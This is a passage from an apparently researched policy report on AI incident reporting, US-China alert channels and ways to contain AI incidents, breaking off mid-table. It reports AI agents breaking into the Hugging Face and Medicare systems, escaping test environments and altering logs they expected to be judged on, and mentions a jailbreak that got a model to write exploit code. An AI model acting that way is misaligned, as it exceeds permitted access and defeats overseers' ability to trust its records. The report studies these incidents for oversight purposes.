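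The government's part of the delay was much shorter, but no reporting duty on companies would have removed it. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, which often received hoaxes and was checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The AI Safety Institute heard about the email only after someone in a minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. Contact between leaders did not help either, although the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

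Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. Auditors found that it sent 117 of 165 notifications to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. It also missed a legal 30-day limit for assessing breaches. If a public agency can miss statutory deadlines for years, a new deadline for AI companies won't do much unless someone checks whether they meet it.

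At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay and supported mandatory reporting. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

What Australia will now require is less clear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported on 10 November that AI companies would have to report hacks. But under the recommendation the government accepted that day, it need only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms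 that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese said national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify, but the length of the notification deadline was still undecided.

### Protecting companies that report

Nobody in Australia had noticed the agent in the Medicare portal, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. A company in that position has to weigh the cost of owning up against the risk of being caught. Let R be what a reported incident costs it in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, S the cost if someone later exposes a cover-up, and q the chance of exposure. If the company cares only about money, it will report when

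R < q × S.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposure of a cover-up would cost a company $50 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the company will report as long as doing so costs less than $10 million, but at 2 per cent that limit falls to $1 million. Governments can therefore encourage reporting by punishing cover-ups more severely, making them easier to discover, or making honest reporting cheaper. SB 53 makes discovery more likely by protecting certain employees who report dangers to the authorities.

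To encourage reporting, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Australia also plans to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. But the same Australian review suggested a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. That would slow first reports, when speed matters most, because a company that fears prosecution will have lawyers check every sentence.

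Governments can reduce this conflict by barring prosecutors from using the report as evidence, while still letting them bring a case based on what they found elsewhere. American aviation goes further. Pilots who report an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Copying the exception for accidents unchanged would be a mistake for AI, because it would remove protection from the incidents that governments most need to hear about.

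### Secrecy and the foreign victim

A first report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing it immediately could help attackers. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. But secrecy can also hide embarrassing facts. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise the Medicare breach without the agency's consent, and the government has released the review's recommendations but not its findings. A reasonable compromise would be to keep reports confidential until the weakness is fixed and then publish a summary by a set date.

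The victim of an incident needs to know much earlier than the public. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's framework for publishing incidents puts those that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". Delaying a public announcement can be sensible because the victim may need time to repair its systems, but it makes no sense to delay telling the victim, who can't start repairs without the facts.

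None of the three sets of rules gives a foreign victim a right to be told about an incident. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its governor, legislature and state agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention other countries. Services Australia had no legal power to make outside companies tell it about breaches affecting the identifiers it issues, as iTnews reported months before the Medicare incident.

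The simplest remedy would be to require a company to notify the organisation its agent entered, and that country's national cyber centre, when it notifies its own government. The company would sometimes be wrong, and it can't notify victims it hasn't identified. Still, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so this requirement with a three-day deadline would have saved almost four weeks. It would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the link.

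### Who investigates afterwards

First reports are often wrong or incomplete, so companies need a routine for correcting them. OpenAI (2026) updated its public notice about Hugging Face eight and 36 days after posting it. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Because companies write all these reports themselves, somebody else has to check them.

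OpenAI invited in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they say they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They also say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. Their 91-page public report gives outsiders far more information than they usually get about a failed internal test.

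But OpenAI also decided what they could look at. It asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report by Wijk and colleagues gives a slightly longer period, beginning on 26 June. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May, so readers can rely only on OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed then.

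METR wants later inquiries to go much deeper. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish basic facts quickly.

Aviation has used a two-stage process like this for decades. Under an international agreement, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built can take part. Investigators aim to issue a preliminary report within 30 days. They work only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the official investigators' report as evidence. Pilots and engineers can therefore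 speak more freely, while courts and prosecutors deal with responsibility separately.

An AI version would be harder to set up. After a crash, the authorities can seal off the wreckage, but the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's servers, often in another country. Investigators would need a legal right to enter and copy records, because a company that invites them in voluntarily can set conditions. Under the aviation rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare case, even though the evidence was mostly in California.

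Companies also have to protect the logs from their own agents. Simon notes that some agents in the Hugging Face case tried to alter the records they expected to be judged on, and that a few of the detected attempts succeeded. A company should therefore copy each log entry, as soon as it is written, to a separate system that its agents can't change.

### The hospital case against the clock

In the hospital case, the company notices its agent at hour 10, four hours after ambulances were first diverted. The table assumes that the company waits until the last moment to report the incident and that the incident is reportable, which it may not be under SB 53 or the EU rules.

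| Time limit from awareness | Latest first report | Time since ambulances were diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Hour 34 | 28 hours |
| 2 days | Hour 58 | 52 hours |
| 72 hours | Hour 82 | 76 hours |
| 5 days | Hour 130 | 124 hours |
| 15 days | Hour 370 | 364 hours |

With a two-day limit, State A could receive the report at hour 58. If the report then sat unread for 36 hours, as OpenAI's email did in Australia, an official would open it at about hour 94. By then the hospital would probably have restored its systems or found the agent on its own.

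These limits suit regulators who want a reasoned account of what happened, but they are too long for an emergency. Under DORA, banks in the EU must already send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They then have 72 hours for a fuller report and about a month for a final one. If the company in State A had the same duty and classified the incident as major at hour 11, its first notification would be due by hour 15.

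The company could send a useful message even within that first hour, because it needs only a few lines: the time the agent entered the hospital's network, the addresses it contacted, whether it has stopped, and the name of an engineer who will answer the phone. The company doesn't need to know why the agent did it. If the message reaches a staffed desk at hour 11, State A can pass it on while ambulances are still being diverted.

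## Warning another government

By hour 11 of the hospital case, an official in State A has a short message from the company and must pass it to States B and C. She can do this in minutes if her government has already settled whom to call, on what line, and how the person who answers can tell the call is genuine. The United States and China have announced a channel for such warnings, but they have made almost none of these details public.

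### The US-China channel so far

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to 2023, when Xi Jinping backed it at a summit near San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to begin work, but four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Talk of a channel resumed in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

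On 20 September, Bessent proposed a plan to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. But Bessent told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to open a hotline, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

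China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. A day later, the leaders agreed on a channel and a continuing dialogue. Washington announced that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share.

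In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews reported him as saying that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, while *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported him as saying that they were establishing one. By either account, the channel was not yet finished. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

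The leaders were supposed to work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no operational details. Trump told NBC afterwards that the two had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters.

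It is doubtful whether the November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave its date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, the Chinese business publication Caixin (財新网) still described it only as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the South China Morning Post reported in early December that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

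By early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the dialogue had met again, and neither government had announced any staff, alert threshold or test date for the channel. They may have settled some of this privately, but governments have much less reason to hide that an emergency line has been tested than to hide its number.

### Three proposals

To fill these gaps, Ruhl (2024) proposes a US-China hotline for civilian and military AI incidents that leaders could use within minutes (*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Lawfare). The two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. Ruhl would add an agreement modelled on the US-Soviet one of 1971. The new agreement might also require each country to announce major training runs and new military AI systems.

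The other two proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum that meets regularly. The forum would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures, and review past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, recommends something much smaller, a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents.

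| | Hotline | Standing dialogue | Narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Karson and Koh |
| Main users | National leaders | Appointed representatives and specialists | Technical and diplomatic staff |
| Military AI | Included | Included, partly through existing defence channels | Civilian agencies run the channel |
| Use in the first hour | Reassure a rival or agree on joint action | Little, unless it has set up a procedure beforehand | Send facts that technicians can check |
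| Main weakness | Leaders know few of the technical facts | Can turn into meetings without results | No duty to send anything |

These designs can be combined. Governments can use a dialogue to write the procedures and a narrow channel to send alerts, and their leaders can speak when an alert looks like the start of a conflict. The two IAPS papers agree on many points, but Karson Elmgren helped write both, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

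Governments should probably build the narrow channel first, because it needs the least agreement, while Ruhl's idea of announcing training runs needs the most. He based it on a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report such runs to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Washington would now be promising Beijing information that it might not collect.

### Who answers, and for how many countries

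The Geneva meeting shows the risk of putting the wrong people together. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Such a mismatch wastes a day at a conference, but during an incident it could leave an engineer giving network addresses to a diplomat who doesn't know how to use them.

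In the hospital case, engineers would be more useful than presidents. But if State B suspected an attack and was preparing to retaliate, only its leaders could call off the retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A technical desk could handle both situations if its duty officer had written permission to call a minister at any hour.

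Karson and Koh suggest, as one option, that the US State Department run the American side with CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand the models. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices with Moscow, has a similar mix, with a State Department director and a military deputy.

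The US-China arrangement began under a finance minister and a vice-premier who negotiate tariffs. Both have the authority to act and already meet regularly. But Karson and Koh warn against letting either side make the channel conditional on broader negotiations, which here would include the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported in November that Beijing was threatening to retaliate against new American chip restrictions, with a deadline for the trade truce in January. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could easily collapse with them.

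A bilateral channel would also leave out State C. Karson and Koh prefer two parties because each extra one adds its own agenda and more coordination, but joining every pair of countries would take a great many lines. For n countries the number is

n(n − 1) / 2,

which comes to 45 lines for ten countries and 435 for thirty. With a central hub, each country needs only one. The drawback is that rivals may tell a hub less than they would tell each other, and that everyone loses contact if the hub fails.

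Countries could avoid most of this work by sharing a tested list of contacts. The UN opened a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents in 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined. Using it to send a message such as "search your hospital networks for this address" would need little new diplomacy. Washington and Beijing could keep their own line for messages they don't want other governments to read.

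### Duty or courtesy

Karson and Koh want a channel with no enforceable commitments. The two governments could set it up quickly, neither would fear a trap, and it would suit a president who rejects international regulation. But a voluntary channel is least reliable when a government has something embarrassing to report. State A, for example, might wait to see whether State B ever found out whose agent it was.

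Some Chinese commentators want more. Before the November talks, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how soon, what to share, and what happens if one fails to notify the other. The commentary, carried in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, is not an official negotiating position. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, also said at a forum in Hong Kong that the two governments should decide which incidents they must report.

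An obligation to warn would be hard to enforce, because neither government can see what the other has kept quiet. Penalties might make things worse, since a government could reduce its risk of being penalised by asking its companies fewer questions. The two governments could more easily put some pressure on each other by making a political commitment to report a short list of incidents, then comparing records at each dialogue meeting. If China had traced an intrusion to an American company's AI agent and never received a warning, its officials could ask why. A government could still hide an incident deliberately, but forgetting to report one would be more awkward.

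Replying is a separate duty, and governments should find it easier to accept. The receiving desk could promise to acknowledge every message within 15 minutes without promising to believe or act on it. If no acknowledgement came, the sender would try a second route, such as the national cyber centre. This rule would have exposed the problem with Services Australia's mailbox within the hour.

### What older channels achieved

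Leaders and officials have used emergency channels since 1963, but it is hard to tell how often the channels helped. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. The cases below are a small selection of the public ones.

| Channel | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1967 | The US explained why its aircraft were flying towards a war zone | Probably helped |
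| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1979 | Carter protested about Afghanistan and Brezhnev replied | The link worked but changed nothing |
| Norway's notice to Russia, 1995 | Norway announced a rocket launch, but radar crews never heard | Failed inside the receiving government |
| Beijing-Washington hotline, 1999 and 2001 | China did not answer | Merely existed |
| US-China defence line, 2020 | A US general denied that an attack was coming | Probably helped |
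| US-China defence line, 2022 and 2023 | China left it dormant | Merely existed |

The 1967 case is the closest to an AI warning. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. The US sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier passed the message on to Egypt. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could check Johnson's claim by watching where the aircraft went.

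In 1979 President Carter used the same hotline to protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied falsely that the Afghan government had invited his troops. Carter said publicly a few days later that this was untrue. A reliable line helps messages arrive, but it doesn't make the senders more honest.

Norway notified Russia weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995. The notice didn't reach the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. The failure occurred between a Russian ministry and a radar station, so a test of a channel for AI warnings should continue until the message reaches a technician who could act on it.

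In 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise US attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly called his Chinese counterpart and told him that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. No attack followed, but there might not have been one even without the call.

Each time China went silent, relations were already bad, and refusing to talk was a way to show displeasure. In 1999 NATO had bombed its embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese pilot had died in a collision with an American spy plane. In 2022 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and in 2023 a Chinese balloon over the United States had caused a row. Karson and Koh add that a call on the defence line needs 48 hours' notice, so the line would be a poor choice for the hospital even when relations are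 good.

A written message is harder to refuse than a phone call. A minister who won't be seen taking a call can still let his technicians read a message without admitting that he has seen it. The Washington-Moscow hotline began as a teleprinter link, partly because text reduces misunderstandings and gives translators time. An AI channel should also start with text and keep the telephone for questions.

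### Keeping a channel in use

Operators in Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages every hour for decades, often passages from literature or encyclopedias. The tests reveal faults early and ensure that someone is always on duty. The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988, have carried more substantial messages. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia still promised to keep announcing its missile launches.

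This is good evidence that rivals can keep sending each other routine notices when relations are very bad. It is weaker evidence about how they would communicate in a crisis. Most of the notices concerned planned events, which a government can describe calmly the day before, but an AI incident also surprises the government that has to send the warning.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. For AI, the routine messages could be a weekly test and a monthly exchange about software flaws that companies have already fixed. Neither would reveal much. Triolo told VOA that a channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and harmless messages let them test those protections before they have to send a sensitive one.

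Godek and Elmgren use the US-China maritime consultations as a model. Officers from both countries have used these talks since 1998 to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue from precedent that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. This overstates how durable the maritime talks have been, since China cancelled them in August 2022 and they resumed only in 2024. A channel that can close for twenty months is a poor way to warn another government, so the talks are a better model for reviewing incidents afterwards.

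Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel because military contacts are more exposed to political shocks. Yet the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a military working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another, on maritime safety, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The civilian AI dialogue has no confirmed meeting for that month. But relations were fairly warm then, and Karson and Koh's argument is about which contacts survive when relations are poor. The military side also had delays, as a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had announced in September, was still unfinished.

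### Judging whether it was an accident

Even if the channel works perfectly and State A writes that its company's agent got into the hospital by accident, State B still has to decide whether to believe it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

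The difficulty is that a guilty government would send the same message. State B can update its suspicion with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a probability:

new odds of attack = old odds × (chance of this message if it is an attack ÷ chance of this message if it is an accident).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that State B starts with a 30 per cent suspicion of an attack. If every innocent government would claim an accident and 90 per cent of attackers would too, the claim is nearly worthless by itself, because hearing it lowers the suspicion only to about 28 per cent.

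Now State A adds the addresses and stolen passwords that the agent used, so that technicians can remove it. If 90 per cent of innocent governments would share these, but only 15 per cent of attackers, State B's suspicion falls to about 6 per cent. If 60 per cent of attackers would share them, perhaps because they had already taken what they wanted, it falls only to about 20 per cent. So State B should give weight to information whose disclosure would harm an attacker, and very little to the tone of the message.

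The warning is also more convincing if the agent broke into systems in State A too, because it then looks less like State A's weapon. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing than one sent after ambulances have been diverted, because an attacker who sent it would be giving up surprise. Logs are useful if State B can match them with its own records, but a log that only the company holds could be forged.

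State A may also be wrong in good faith. Its desk officer is passing on what a company told her, and the company may be hiding something. A criminal may have hijacked the agent. Her own country's intelligence service may have been using it without telling her department. She may therefore sincerely say "Our government did not order this" with no way to check whether it is true.

Even a detailed explanation may not convince another government. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killing three Chinese journalists, the United States said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong location for it. It sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain the error, and later paid compensation and disciplined intelligence officers. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Most of the evidence was American, and China could not inspect it.

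Karson and Koh deal with this by keeping attribution out of the channel. The channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers, and governments would handle clearly hostile incidents elsewhere. This stops the two desks from arguing about blame while an agent is still loose. But at hour 11 nobody knows whether the incident is hostile, so a government that wanted to keep quiet could claim the incident belonged elsewhere. It would be safer to treat every incident as suitable for the channel until someone has good evidence of an attack.

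Attackers could also use the channel as cover. A state could release a supposedly runaway AI agent into a rival's power grid, then promptly send an alert expressing regret for the accident. States can already deny responsibility without a channel, but a state using one would at least have to supply details that the victim could test, and a third such accident in a year would be hard to believe.

State B doesn't have to decide in the first hour whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. Either way, it would block the addresses, isolate the damaged computers and restore the hospital's systems. Only retaliation depends on which it was, so a first warning is good enough if it helps the technicians and gives State B's leaders a reason to wait for the evidence.

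### The first message about the hospital

State B also has to know that the message came from State A. As of 2026, software can imitate an official's voice well enough that a telephone call is poor proof of identity. The two desks could exchange public keys in person beforehand. State A's desk would sign each message with its secret key, and State B's software would check the signature with the matching public key. For anything urgent, a second official would call back on a number from the agreed list, not one given in the message. The equipment should be separate from any network a runaway agent might reach, since agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify records.

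A standard form would save time. Karson and Koh suggest building one from existing systems for classifying AI incidents, including the OECD's reporting framework. Those systems can record many details that matter to researchers later, but the first message should fit on a page and separate facts from guesses.

In the draft below, the company cuts off the agent's access half an hour after noticing it. State A's desk sends the message to State B 20 minutes after receiving the company's report. All times in the draft count from the first intrusion.

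| Status | Text of the message |
|---|---|
| Heading | Urgent alert no. 1, State A to State B, sent at 11:20. Please acknowledge by 11:35. |
| Known | An AI agent run by a company in State A entered the network of a hospital in your country at 0:00. The hospital's name and the addresses used are attached. |
| Known | The company revoked the agent's passwords at 10:30. |
| Known | The agent also contacted systems in another country, which we are alerting separately. |
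| Suspected | The agent changed files on the hospital's servers before 6:00. This may have caused a failure there. |
| Suspected | The agent acted without instructions. The company has found none, but nobody outside the company has checked. |
| Unknown | Whether anyone has been hurt, whether the agent copied patients' records, and whether any part of it is still running. |
| Unknown | Whether an outsider took control of the agent. |
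| Request | Block the attached addresses, keep your logs, and tell us at once about any activity after 10:30. |
| Contact | The company's duty engineer and our duty officer, on the numbers attached. Next update at 13:00, even if we have nothing new. |

The draft doesn't use the word "accident" because State A doesn't yet know whether the incident was one, and an early claim that proved false would make its next message harder to believe. For the same reason, State A reports that the company revoked the passwords but doesn't promise that the agent has stopped. The two governments could also agree in advance that a warning is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the EU code provides for companies' reports.

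State C should receive its own version, with the addresses found in its systems but without the hospital's name. It needs the addresses to search its computers and doesn't need to know which hospital in State B has a weak network.

State B's first reply could be a single line confirming receipt. A second, perhaps within two hours, would report what only State B can know: that ambulances have been diverted since hour 6, whether any patient has been harmed, and whether the attached addresses appear in the hospital's records. If State B's technicians find that the agent was still changing files at 10:50, the company has not stopped it, and State A needs to know that before its 13:00 update.

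## Stopping an incident from spreading

If the agent is still changing the hospital's files at 10:50, revoking its passwords has not been enough, and someone has to try a stronger measure. State B can protect its own networks, but it cannot order a company in State A to act, so for anything beyond those networks it depends on the company or on State A's government. Each of them needs fire-breaks that already work and a named person who may use them without calling a meeting.

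### Six fire-breaks

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe. Times without a date are estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

| Measure | Who can do it | Time needed | Reach across borders | What innocent users lose | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The company running it, or the owner of a system it entered | Minutes | Each can cancel only the credentials it controls | The task the agent was doing | With new credentials that open fewer systems |
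| Limit a model's tools | The developer, or a customer for its own agents | Minutes to hours | Wherever the developer serves the model | Web access or the ability to run code | One tool or task at a time |
| Suspend a service | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours (June 2026) | Every country with users | All work that depends on the model | Often for selected users first |
| Isolate a network | The network's owner | Minutes to hours | None beyond that network | Email, shared records, links to other sites | One checked system at a time |
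| Halt a training run | The developer | About 2½ hours (September 2026) | Wherever the computers are | Nothing at first, later a delayed product | From the last saved copy |
| Shut down computing capacity | The data centre's operator, or a government with the legal power | Hours | Every country whose services run there | Unrelated services, possibly including hospitals | Essential services first |

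The order is only rough. Halting a training run costs customers nothing that day, while isolating a hospital's network can delay treatment within minutes.

An agent's credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Revoking them harms the fewest people, but it works only if the company knows which ones the agent holds. Some may belong to other organisations, and only those organisations can revoke them.

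After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from doing research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It later let them run code again under tighter restrictions and assessed each task before letting it resume.

Governments mostly act through companies. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, but it can't use this power to switch off the same model in Brazil. To shut down a whole data centre, a government would probably have to rely on emergency or national-security powers written for other purposes, and the operator's customers in other countries would lose service without having a say.

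### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can suspend a hosted model because the weights stay on its own servers, so it can stop answering users' requests. If it publishes the weights, users can download the model and run their copies without any contact with the developer. Those copies work just as well even if the developer deletes the original. According to TechCentral, no authority anywhere can recall or pause a model once its weights are published.

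Governments can still order websites to remove a model's files and forbid cloud companies to host them. These orders make the model harder to get, but they don't remove copies on private machines or in countries that ignore them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent obey an order to delete it, ten copies remain, and any of those ten people can post it again.

The remaining ways to contain an incident involving such a model are outside the model itself. Owners can isolate their networks, software makers can repair the flaws the model exploits, and a cloud company can close the account of someone using it for an attack. These measures require many people to cooperate, whereas one company can switch off a hosted model.

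### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government restricted both.

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'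 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

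It is doubtful that the law goes that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The letter also treated giving a foreigner access to the model as an export. But users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, apparently because existing law might not. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

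The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

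If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, however. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which suggests a false alarm, but that too is Anthropic's account. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the order, arguing that a government facing a possible leak of dangerous capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. This would be more convincing if the suspension had been short, or if the letter, which didn't mention cybersecurity, had told Anthropic what to fix.

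The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But the filter blocks harmless programming requests more often too, so the incident still affected users after the suspension ended.

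Users abroad lost access when Americans did, with no warning. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that developers in India had only just begun experimenting with the models. Businesses could switch to an older Claude model, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures first, so companies that had built Fable 5 into their products couldn't always switch quickly.

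Americans got some access back sooner. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. When Fable 5 returned worldwide, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

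Nobody ordered the companies to pause training in 2026. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents got out of test and training environments, and OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to restart.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
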